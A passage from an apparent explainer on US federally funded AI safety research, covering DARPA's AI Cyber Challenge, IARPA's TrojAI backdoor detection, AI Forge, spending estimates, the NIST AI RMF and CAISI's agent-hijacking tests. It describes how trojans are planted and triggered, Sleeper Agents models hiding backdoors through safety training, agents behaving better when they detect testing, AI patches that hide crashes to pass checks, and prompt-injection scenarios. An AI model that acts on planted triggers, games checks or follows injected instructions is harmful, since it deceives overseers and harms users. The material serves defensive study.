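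Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique in which a program feeds millions of slightly altered inputs to the software until it crashes. Fuzzing is fast, but if the software accepts only valid PDF files, for example, nearly all random inputs fail at the first check. A language model can read the code, work out what a valid file looks like and write a short script that produces one. The fuzzer then starts from that file and can test code much deeper in the program.

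The totals come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and the agency's earlier account of the semifinal.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70 and later corrected it to 63, so older articles give lower percentages. The improvement since the semifinal is real, but part of it comes from a rule change. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only after triggering the flaw itself, which hurt teams that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. The final dropped this requirement.

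Nobody had planted the 18 real flaws. Six were in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and the teams supplied patches for 11. These may be the most persuasive results of the competition, because the organizers did not control how hard the flaws were to find.

DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152 and noted that companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a bug. This comparison makes the AI systems look cheaper than they were, because the $152 is the cost of one success of any kind by any team, whether an input, a patch, a judged warning or a correct set of links, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models during the final and found 54 different planted flaws, which is about $6,600 per flaw. Neither figure includes the prizes or two years of engineers'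 work. Still, $6,600 is well within the range of what companies already pay, and the teams used only about $82,000 of the $350,000 available to them for language models.

Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219.4 points and received $3 million. Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, came third with 210.7 points and received $1.5 million. Theori would have finished second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions.

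Zhang and colleagues found that reliability mattered at least as much as clever technique. One system produced more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw, then ran out of memory on the computer that coordinated its work. Another team lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them. Even the winner's system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project.

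To see how hard the challenges were, the researchers ran ordinary fuzzing on all 63 flaws under ideal conditions. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing had missed, probably mostly because of their language models. But they also missed some that fuzzing could find. A system that had applied standard techniques without breaking down would have placed in the top three.

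The patching results were more worrying. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, patched 53 of the flaws well enough to pass every automatic check, but experts who read the patches found that 20 were wrong. A simpler patching agent did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by putting an arbitrary limit on an infinite loop. One changed the colors at the edges of images.

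After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered the seven teams another $1.4 million for using their systems on important real software. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. The teams had found 83 flaws by the time the offer ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The finalists also agreed to release their systems as open-source software. Those systems ran on models from mid-2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what a similar system could do with a model from late 2026.

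### Hidden triggers and the TrojAI program

IARPA's TrojAI program studied sabotage of AI models. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that a trigger in the input sets off. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, a NIST presentation, gives the example of a traffic sign classifier. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained model reads normal stop signs correctly, so it passes its tests, but anyone can make it misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a yellow sticker on it.

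IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, describes on its *TrojAI* program page a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but that an attacker has trained to treat anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian. Agencies often start from models that others have trained on data nobody could fully check. IARPA therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models for such tampering without help from their developers.

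IARPA announced the program in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The program ended with a final report dated January 23, 2026. IARPA paid four main contractors: the chip designer Arm, the security contractor Peraton and two research institutes, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute. NIST and three other research organizations ran the tests. IARPA's page does not list a budget for the program.

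*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tests worked. NIST trained large sets of models, some clean and some with trojans, and gave the contractors one set to practice on. The contractors built software that estimated the probability that a model contained a trojan. NIST then ran the software on models the contractors had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet, and published the scores. The first round in 2020 used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models.

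Two methods of finding trojans worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick and works well on small models, but in a large model the traces of a trojan are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion looks for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many different inputs. If a tiny yellow square makes the model read every sign as a speed limit sign, the square is probably the trigger. This method takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

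In the language model round, the best entries from four teams separated clean models from trojaned ones perfectly, but NIST had admitted a trojaned model only if its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier question-answering round the detectors had worked well on weaker triggers. Still, an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, so the perfect scores overstate how safe a defender would be.

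The evaluators also tried to detect trojans in the language models while the models were running. They averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, over texts that set off the trojan and subtracted the average for texts that didn't. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space, and a new text whose activations point strongly in that direction is probably triggering the trojan. This worked almost perfectly for the typical trojan, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. However, the method needs examples that contain the trigger, and finding those is much of the defender's problem.

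Reese and colleagues concluded that clean models can have "natural" trojans. A model whose training images always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if somebody had planted it. These shortcuts caused many false alarms, but they also mean that tools for detecting sabotage can find ordinary training errors, which makes the findings relevant to AI safety as well as security.

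Removing a trojan is harder than finding one. The contractors' methods weakened trojans, but nobody could remove one completely without making the model worse at its normal tasks, or be certain that a repaired model was clean. Anthropic researchers and their colleagues had the same difficulty earlier in the Sleeper Agents experiment, which the final report reviews. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and one kind of training sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

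Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible triggers to search, and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Among the things they list as missing from TrojAI are AI agents, advanced reasoning models and models with more than about seven billion parameters. Companies and agencies are now adopting these models. So the program produced good public test sets and a clear account of the problem, but no reliable way to check a frontier model for trojans. Reese and colleagues expect other DARPA and IARPA programs to take up the work.

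### Weapons risks and the Energy Department

A national security memorandum of October 2024 gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) the lead in classified testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, evaluators have to know whether its answers are correct. Much of that knowledge is classified, and the NNSA employs people who have it.

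The public knows more about the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) work with Anthropic than about its other AI safety work. Anthropic said in August 2025 that NNSA had been testing Claude models for nuclear risks since 2024, and that the two had built a filter to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In early tests, the filter was right about 96 percent of the time. Such a filter lets the company use some of the government's knowledge without seeing its secrets. The detailed results of NNSA's model tests are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much help the models gave.

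The Energy Department is less clearly responsible for chemical and biological risks, but its national laboratories have expertise in both and take part in the testing task force that NIST's center set up in November 2024.

There is also no public figure for the cost of testing AI models for weapons risks. In July 2025 Congress gave NNSA a one-time FY2025 appropriation of $115 million to speed up its national security missions with AI. That money is for using AI, and probably little, if any, of it pays for this testing.

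### AI Forge

The main new program of 2026 is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June as a joint program with NIST's testing center. It covers the interpretability, control and robustness research that the AI Action Plan had called for. University teams will do the research, and frontier AI companies are to give them access to models and computing power that universities cannot afford.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect problems whose solutions have no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly convincing, because companies that sell AI agents already have good reason to stop them from leaking customers' data or deleting files. The argument is stronger for some of the problems the agencies chose, such as how to keep an agent from carrying secrets from one classification level to another, which few commercial customers need. The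 agencies chose the problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies.

NSF lists 15 research challenges across the program's three areas. One interpretability challenge is to find out why an agent failed after a long series of steps when the investigator can't look inside the model. This research would be useful to the government, which buys most of its models from companies that keep their inner workings secret. The agencies also want automated explanations of what a model is doing, but warn that these could be fluent but wrong, which would be worse than having no explanation.

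For the challenges in control, researchers are to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, and to build enclosures that limit what it can reach and ways to correct it while it runs. Checking each action before it happens would make the agent too slow to be useful, so one proposal is to hold only high-stakes actions for approval and check samples of the rest afterward. In another challenge, DARPA wants tests that predict how an agent will behave outside the laboratory, because an agent that works out it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

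The official notice, reproduced in Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), lists funding of $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to one year. One-year projects can keep up with a field in which models go out of date within months, and the agencies plan to revise the list of challenges every six months. But such short projects are a poor fit for the slower mathematical work that guarantees require, and for doctoral students, who need several years of funding.

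DARPA asked universities in June what they could contribute to AI Forge and received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge* program page. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* lists the next steps as a call for short proposals and a first "Pitch Day". A nonprofit is to run the forum in which universities, companies and officials choose and manage the projects. NSF expected the forum to open in summer 2026, but in October DARPA still described it as planned. The stopgap law's ban on new projects could delay the forum further, unless DARPA had already put FY2026 funds into AI Forge.

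## How much does the United States spend on AI safety research in total?

No official total exists. The government publishes a yearly figure for all its AI research, about $4.2 billion for FY2025, but doesn't say how much goes to safety. The known programs dedicated to AI safety add up to roughly $16 million for FY2026. Adding research on robustness and sabotage raises the total to between $40 million and $75 million. Including everything that could be called "trustworthy AI" raises it to between $150 million and $390 million, though most of that last range depends on a guess about how agencies divide their AI budgets.

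### What the official AI figure counts

The $4.2 billion figure comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. NITRD grew out of a 1991 law on supercomputing and must report to Congress every year. Agencies sort their research into 12 categories, and NITRD calls the money in the AI category "Core AI". Agencies also estimate how much they spend on AI research in the other 11 categories, which NITRD calls the "AI Crosscut".

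According to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*, core AI includes general methods for machine vision, chips designed for neural networks, and security problems specific to AI, such as attacks that exploit flaws in a system's goals. Research on robots belongs to the crosscut. The totals below, in millions of dollars, come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

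| | Core AI | AI Crosscut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024, final budget | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| FY2025, estimate based on appropriations | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| FY2026 budget request | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

For FY2026, these figures show only what the president requested, although NITRD published them in May 2026, months after Congress had settled that year's budgets for NIST and NSF. The actual FY2026 total is probably much higher than $2.8 billion, because Congress gave NSF, for example, more than twice what the president had requested.

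The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has the most AI research of any agency in the tables. It accounts for about $1.26 billion, or 30 percent, of the FY2025 total, and it reported most of that as crosscut. This category could include a laboratory that uses machine learning to sort images of cells but does not study AI safety.

NITRD describes six focus areas within core AI. One, security and resilience, covers interpretability, controllability and defenses against tampering with models, which is close to the definition of AI safety research. Another covers standards and evaluations. But the tables divide the money by agency and category, not by focus area, so readers can't tell from them whether security and resilience received $20 million or $400 million.

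Related work also appears in other categories. Research on guarantees for autonomous machines comes under networked physical systems, and some research on secure AI comes under cybersecurity. DARPA reported $261.9 million of cybersecurity research for FY2025 and put none of it in the AI Crosscut. It was running the AI Cyber Challenge that year, so it either reported the competition as core AI or left it out of the AI total.

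NITRD's budget tables leave out some agencies. IARPA, for example, takes part in NITRD but has no row, so the tables don't show what its TrojAI program cost. NITRD's online dashboard leaves out more because it covers only nondefense research. The Defense Department, including DARPA, accounted for about a fifth of the FY2025 total.

Searching for the word "trustworthy" doesn't isolate safety spending either, because the government also uses it for AI research in general. In 2024, NITRD published a progress report on federal AI research of every kind, titled "Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence R&D" (ExecutiveGov, 2024).

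### An estimate in three steps

The only way to get a total for AI safety research is to add up spending by individual programs. FY2026 is the best year to use because it is the latest completed fiscal year.

The narrow figure has two parts. The first is funding for NIST's AI testing center, which congressional appropriators set at up to $10 million for FY2026. Counting all of it slightly overstates the total, since only part of the center's work is AI safety research.

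The other part is NSF's grants for safe machine learning. NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round and set a January 2024 deadline for the second. If the second round was as large, the program totals $21.8 million. Open Philanthropy contributed about $5 million of that, which leaves $16.8 million of federal money, or $5.6 million a year over three years, a common length for such grants. Adding this to the first part brings the narrow total to about $16 million.

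The middle figure adds two DARPA programs, AI Quantified and SABER (which attacks military AI systems to test them), as well as TrojAI. DARPA spends this money contract by contract. In May 2025, for example, it awarded an AI Quantified contract to the research institute SRI International (SAM Daily, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, 2025). The estimate assumes that each program costs between $10 million and $25 million a year. This range is a guess, but it is plausible because the AI Cyber Challenge offered about $15 million a year in prizes. TrojAI ended in January 2026, so only a third of a year's funding for it falls in FY2026.

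The AI Cyber Challenge itself is not in the middle figure, because it was AI security research and had ended before FY2026 began.

The wide figure adds the $46 million left in NIST's main AI line for FY2026 after the testing center's share. It also adds research at other agencies that could be called trustworthy AI, which is harder to estimate. NSF, the Energy Department (without its nuclear weapons agency) and the Defense Department (without DARPA) together had about $1,380 million of core AI research in FY2025. If 5 to 20 percent of that concerns trustworthy AI, it adds $69 million to $276 million, less the NSF grants already counted. Twenty percent is probably too high, since security and resilience, one of core AI's six focus areas, would get about 17 percent if all six received the same amount.

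The table shows the sum in millions of dollars.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI testing center | 10 | 10 |
| NSF's grants for safe machine learning | 6 | 6 |
| Narrow total | 16 | 16 |
| AI Quantified and SABER | 20 | 50 |
| TrojAI, last four months | 3 | 8 |
| Middle total | 39 | 74 |
| Rest of NIST's main AI line | 46 | 46 |
| Share of core AI at NSF, Energy and Defense | 63 | 270 |
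| Wide total | 148 | 390 |

The middle figure is the most useful of the three. The narrow figure leaves out research that plainly belongs, such as work on detecting sabotaged models, only because a military or intelligence agency paid for it. The wide figure includes research on fairness and privacy, which fall outside AI safety.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

The 5 to 20 percent range is the largest source of error. Moving from one end to the other changes the total by about $207 million, far more than all the named programs combined.

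Including classified work could only raise the total. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests AI models for nuclear risks, had an estimated $79.9 million for core AI research in FY2025. Most of that probably funds the agency's own use of AI, but if even a tenth went to safety research, it would add about $8 million, half the narrow figure. The total also does not cover testing by the intelligence agencies.

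Double counting could make the total too high. For instance, NIST helps pay for the University of Maryland's institute on trustworthy AI, so some of the same dollars may be in both NIST's line and NSF's share.

Agencies have also announced money that they have not spent. AI Forge, a joint DARPA and NSF program on interpretability, control and robustness, is entirely AI safety research, but the estimate includes nothing for it in FY2026. Its forum, run by the nonprofit Riverside Research, has since started work. The program's website lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects. A second call for short proposals closed on November 6, 2026, and winners can expect about $1.5 million each for one year.

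DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. Ten would cost $15 million, nearly doubling the narrow figure. AI Forge's budget understates the cost of the research, because universities must leave cloud computing out of their main budgets.

### AI for science gets far more

The fairest comparison is with total federal spending on AI research, since both are yearly research budgets. The narrow figure for safety research is 0.4 percent of the FY2025 total, the middle figure is between 1 and 2 percent, and the wide figure is between 4 and 9 percent. The safety figures and the total are a year apart, but that matters little next to the other uncertainties.

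The Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI to speed up science, is a more striking comparison. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, starting at the Energy Department, and it now involves more than 15 agencies. In July 2026, the White House announced over $5 billion in federal commitments. The Energy Department had selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

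The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 18 challenges, none of which is about making AI itself safe. Their goals include finding the causes of chronic disease, planning the power grid, designing new materials and speeding up the design of nuclear weapons components. However, scientists who let AI run a laboratory will have to make it reliable enough for the job.

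The ratio of $5 billion to $16 million, more than 300 to 1, is misleading because the commitments cover several years and Congress has yet to appropriate some of the money. According to Skinner, the Defense Department said it was on track to commit more than $200 million in FY2026 and over $1.3 billion in FY2027, so about a quarter of the $5 billion depends on a fiscal year that has no full budget. The commitments also pay for expensive equipment, while much AI safety research needs only salaries and computing time. NSF's largest commitment is $380 million for 20 automated laboratories, GovCon Wire reported.

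The Defense Department's FY2026 contribution to Genesis is a better comparison because it covers the same year as the estimate. That contribution was $200 million, between three and five times the middle figure for AI safety research across the whole government.

### Private money

Philanthropists now spend more on AI safety than the federal government does, unless almost all federal AI research labeled "trustworthy" is counted as safety research. The best current source is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund updates regularly. The amounts it lists for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million. The funders' expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion.

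Those sums are too large for a fair comparison. They cover the whole world and include policy work, training programs and career grants. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is a forecast, and it covers catastrophic risks in general. By mid-October, Coefficient's public database showed about $287 million in grants for the year from the two funds that Manifund counts, though the database omits some very large grants.

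A closer match is the $351 million that Coefficient says it committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. That is roughly five to nine times the middle federal figure, though it also includes training and recruitment, which the federal estimate mostly leaves out.

Single grants are easier to compare. Coefficient is giving Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, more than $70 million over two years. That is over $35 million a year, more than twice the narrow estimate for the entire federal government. For university research on AI safety, NSF's funding was similar in size to that of Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academic research. Schmidt gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, about what NSF gave to 11 in its first round of grants for safe machine learning.

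Adding nonprofits' budgets to their donors' budgets would count the same money twice. For example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and its main supporters included Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Company spending is much harder to measure. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes is both safety work and product development, and a company can count the engineer's salary as either. Public pledges are easier to find but can be misleading. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The pledge averages $50 million a year over five years, which is within the range of the middle federal figure, but it is computing power rather than cash.

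The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By November it had not published a list of the grants. The foundation's definition of resilience includes defenses against pandemics and AI's effects on young people, so only some of the money is for AI safety research.

### Why other estimates differ

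Longterm Wiki estimates worldwide AI safety funding at $500 million to $700 million a year, with about $300 million from companies, $200 million from philanthropists and $100 million from governments. The source is weak, and its philanthropic figure is out of date, since Coefficient alone gave twice as much in 2025. The company figure may be just as old. The government figure isn't comparable with the American estimate because it also includes Britain and the European Union.

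Other totals count only government safety institutes. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, compares the money that governments had announced for their institutes. This leaves out DARPA and NSF, so American spending looks lower than it is. The group also had to assume that the European Union's initial budget would last five years.

*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) overstates the testing center's operating budget for FY2026 as $55 million. Congress told NIST to spend at least that much on all its AI research, and the center's share was at most $10 million.

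The largest figures in news coverage usually measure spending other than research. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found that federal spending on AI contracts was rising sharply, with most of the activity at the Defense Department. If an agency buys a chatbot for its staff, the purchase counts toward that total even if no one has studied how the chatbot fails.

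## What is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and how does funded research feed into it?

The AI RMF is a guide for organizations that build or use AI systems and want to find, measure and reduce the risks. NIST published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. Most of it covers how organizations should make decisions about AI. It contains no tests, so an organization that wants to measure a risk has to find a test elsewhere, and for many risks of recent AI systems no good test exists yet. Federally funded researchers are working on some of the missing tests.

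### A voluntary guide that Congress ordered

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organizations of any size in any industry. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* website.

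The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so a film recommender that is often wrong can pose a smaller risk than an insulin pump that is wrong once a year. NIST sets no limit on acceptable risk. Each organization decides how much to accept, within the laws that already apply to it. The closest thing to a rule covers unacceptable risks, for example where severe harm is already happening or a catastrophe is possible. In those cases, NIST wrote that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk, but the organization still decides when a risk is unacceptable.

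NIST lists seven traits of trustworthy AI. The table applies them to a model that a hospital might use for triage (deciding which patients need a doctor first).

| Trait | What it could mean for a triage model |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It ranks patients correctly at this hospital, and goes on doing so |
| Safe | Its failures don't endanger patients |
| Secure and resilient | Attackers can't change its rankings or steal its data, and the hospital can cope if it breaks down |
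| Accountable and transparent | Patients can find out that the hospital uses it, and somebody answers for the results |
| Explainable and interpretable | Staff can learn how it produced a ranking and what the ranking means |
| Privacy-enhanced | It reveals no more about patients than the task requires |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It doesn't serve some groups worse than others without a medical reason |

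Validity and reliability are the foundation for the other traits, since a model that protects patients' privacy but ranks them wrongly is useless. The traits can also conflict. If a hospital sees only a few patients with a rare disease, hiding their identities may distort the data enough to make the model less accurate for them. NIST leaves the organization to resolve such conflicts.

AI safety researchers use "interpretability" to mean the study of how a model works internally, which is closer to what NIST calls "explainability". In the AI RMF, interpretability concerns what an output means to the person using it.

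### The four functions in a hospital

The core of the framework divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Together they contain 72 short statements of what an organization should have in place, and organizations can pick the ones that suit them. Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a model that reads vital signs and nurses' notes in the emergency department and flags patients who need a doctor immediately. (The hospital and its numbers are fictional.)

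Govern covers the people and rules that the other functions depend on. The hospital makes one executive responsible for the decision, adds the model to a list of all its AI systems, and plans how the department will work if the vendor's servers go down. The framework gives no number for risk tolerance, so the hospital sets its own. Nurses at this hospital miss about 8 of every 100 patients who need a doctor immediately, and the board decides that the model must miss no more than that.

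Under Map, the hospital works out what the model is for and what could go wrong. The vendor trained it on adults, so the hospital rules out using it for children. A missed heart attack could kill someone, while a false alarm takes a doctor away from another patient. Nurses will be able to overrule the model, but NIST warns that people often think AI systems are more objective than humans, so a busy nurse may stop questioning it. The hospital then makes a first decision about whether to go ahead.

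Next, in the Measure function, the hospital tests the model on the records of 2,000 of its own past patients, because results from the vendor's test hospitals might not apply to them. Of the 100 patients who needed a doctor immediately, the model misses 6, while nurses had missed 8. The model therefore meets the board's limit, though a difference of two patients could easily be chance.

NIST also suggests breaking results down by group. Four of the six missed patients were among the 25 who were over 80, a miss rate of 16 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for the other 75. Under the framework, someone who didn't build the model should take part in the assessment, and the hospital should write down what it couldn't measure, such as whether nurses will get worse at triage once they rely on the model.

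Manage means acting on the results. An organization can reduce a risk, transfer it (through insurance, for instance), avoid it or accept it. This hospital avoids the largest risk by leaving patients over 80 to the nurses, and accepts the rest. It also compares the model with alternatives that don't involve AI, such as hiring another nurse. After the launch it tracks missed patients, reports incidents to staff and the vendor, and authorizes the head nurse to switch the model off. When the vendor updates the model, the hospital has to measure again, because the old results came from a different model.

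### From a general guide to specific ones

The framework covers both film recommenders and emergency rooms, so it can't go into much detail about either. NIST therefore planned from the start for Profiles, which adapt the framework to one technology or use. It has also started more specific projects on security. Only one of the documents in the table is finished.

| | Starting point | Status |
|---|---|---|
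| Generative AI profile | AI RMF | Published July 26, 2024 |
| Critical infrastructure profile | AI RMF | Concept note, April 7, 2026 |
| Cybersecurity profile for AI | NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Preliminary draft, December 16, 2025 |
| Security control overlays | NIST's catalog of security controls | Concept paper, August 2025; outline of one volume, January 2026 |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | New work | Launched February 2026 |

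The generative AI profile covers systems that produce text, images and other content, and adds suggested actions for 12 risks. An anonymous summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the risks, which include confabulation (false statements that a model presents as fact), information that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and weaknesses in information security. Confabulation would matter to the hospital if its model also wrote summaries for the doctors, since the model might invent a symptom.

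The profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* home page, it is meant to guide operators toward specific practices for managing risk when they use AI.

The cybersecurity profile is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to protecting an organization's computers and data, rather than on the AI Risk Management Framework. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft written by staff of NIST and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and countering attacks that use AI. All three concern security, so a triage model that was merely inaccurate would be outside the profile's subject. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to follow the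 preliminary draft with an "initial public draft" in 2026.

The overlays are the most concrete of these projects. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalog of security controls, such as event logging and limits on what each user account can do. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them. The planned series has an overview and four volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents.

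One example in NIST (2026), the outline of the predictive AI volume, is "least privilege", the rule that people should have only the access their jobs require. Most organizations with a cybersecurity program already apply it to employees. The overlay would extend it to the parts of the AI system, so that the model and the software feeding it data also get only the access they need. The outline's two scenarios are a model that predicts machine breakdowns and one that screens job applicants.

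NIST meant to publish drafts of the overview and the first volume by the third quarter of FY2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The schedule has apparently slipped, because the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only the concept paper and the outline when NIST updated it on October 20, 2026. NIST renamed the project in that update, in line with the September order on "Super Intelligence".

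NIST's testing center is trying to get technical standards written for AI agents. The AI Agent Standards Initiative has three parts, according to *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization that coordinates voluntary standards. NIST will help industry develop standards and lead in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols for agents, and research agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank that receives a request, for example, needs to know whether it comes from an agent, whose agent it is and what the customer has allowed it to do.

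According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), NIST began the initiative by requesting comments on securing agents, due March 9, 2026, and on a paper about agent identity, due April 2. It also planned listening sessions on what keeps industries such as finance from adopting AI. In a keynote for an ANSI summit that year, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. Standards are well behind the products, since the public can already buy agents that send email and make purchases.

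### What the White House wanted removed

The AI Action Plan orders the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and NIST repeats the order in a notice on the framework's website. The order affects less of the text than one might expect. The main text of the 2023 framework doesn't contain the word "misinformation" or the phrase "climate change". Its closest reference to climate is a recommendation to assess the environmental impact of training and running AI models. The generative AI profile is more closely related to misinformation, since it lists "information integrity" as one of its 12 risks.

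Diversity, equity and inclusion appear most clearly in one of the six categories under Govern. Its two recommendations are that a diverse team should inform decisions about AI risk, and that the organization should define who oversees an AI system and how people and the system share the work. The second is a safety measure in any hospital, and NIST will have to put it somewhere else if it deletes the whole category. Fairness is not on the White House's list, so the hospital's discovery about patients over 80 would presumably still count as a reason to act.

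More than a year after the Action Plan, NIST had not published a revised framework. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the plan in a March presentation to its outside advisers, and in August the framework's website still described it as in progress. At the end of September, NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) listed the framework under its old name. Version 1.0 therefore remains the current version. NIST had promised a formal review by 2028 in any case. Congress may change the agency's instructions before then, since the House Science Committee held a hearing in January 2026 partly to prepare for renewing the 2020 Act.

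### Measurement as a research problem

Measure is the largest of the four functions, with 22 of the 72 recommendations. An organization following all of them would use documented tests, under conditions close to real use, to show that its system is valid, safe, secure, explainable, private and fair. For a triage model this is mostly feasible, because the hospital has records of past cases and their outcomes.

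Measuring risk is much harder for a general-purpose model or an agent. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts didn't agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk. It advises organizations to record and track the risks that nobody can measure yet. That is sensible, but an organization can do this without learning how large those risks are.

Much of the research in the previous sections concerns these gaps. For example, NIST recommends evaluating the security of an AI system before use, but a hospital that buys a large language model can't reliably tell whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. IARPA's TrojAI program studied this problem for about six years, and still nobody can reliably detect backdoors in these models. NIST also recommends showing that a system can fail safely when it meets something outside its knowledge. NSF's grants for safe machine learning and DARPA's work on mathematical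 guarantees address this problem. The recommendation to explain how a model works depends on interpretability research like that planned for AI Forge.

NIST also wrote in 2023 that systems meant to assist or replace people need a human baseline, and that such baselines are hard to standardize because AI systems do tasks differently from people. In November 2026, almost four years after the framework, NIST published draft guidance on uplift, which covers one such comparison, between people who have a model's help and people who don't.

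NIST also runs tests that outsiders can use. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). This could help organizations that have no test data of their own, but a hospital would still need to test a model on its own patients, even if the model got a good grade on NIST's data.

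### From a hijacking experiment to guidance

Agent hijacking is the best example for tracing how research becomes guidance. An agent receives its user's request and the material it reads, such as an email or a web page, as one combined text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions from its user. The fictional hospital would have this problem if it replaced its triage model with an agent that reads referral letters and sends messages.

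CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests that the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published in January 2025. Its staff started from AgentDojo, a free set of tests by researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo puts an agent in a simulated office, travel service, workplace chat or bank. The agent gets an ordinary task from its user, but the data it reads contains an instruction to do something harmful. If the agent follows that instruction, the hijacking has succeeded.

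The staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding scenarios with worse consequences. In the new scenarios, a hijacked agent would run an attacker's program on the user's computer, send the user's files to a stranger, or write phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they tested was among the models most resistant to the standard AgentDojo attacks.

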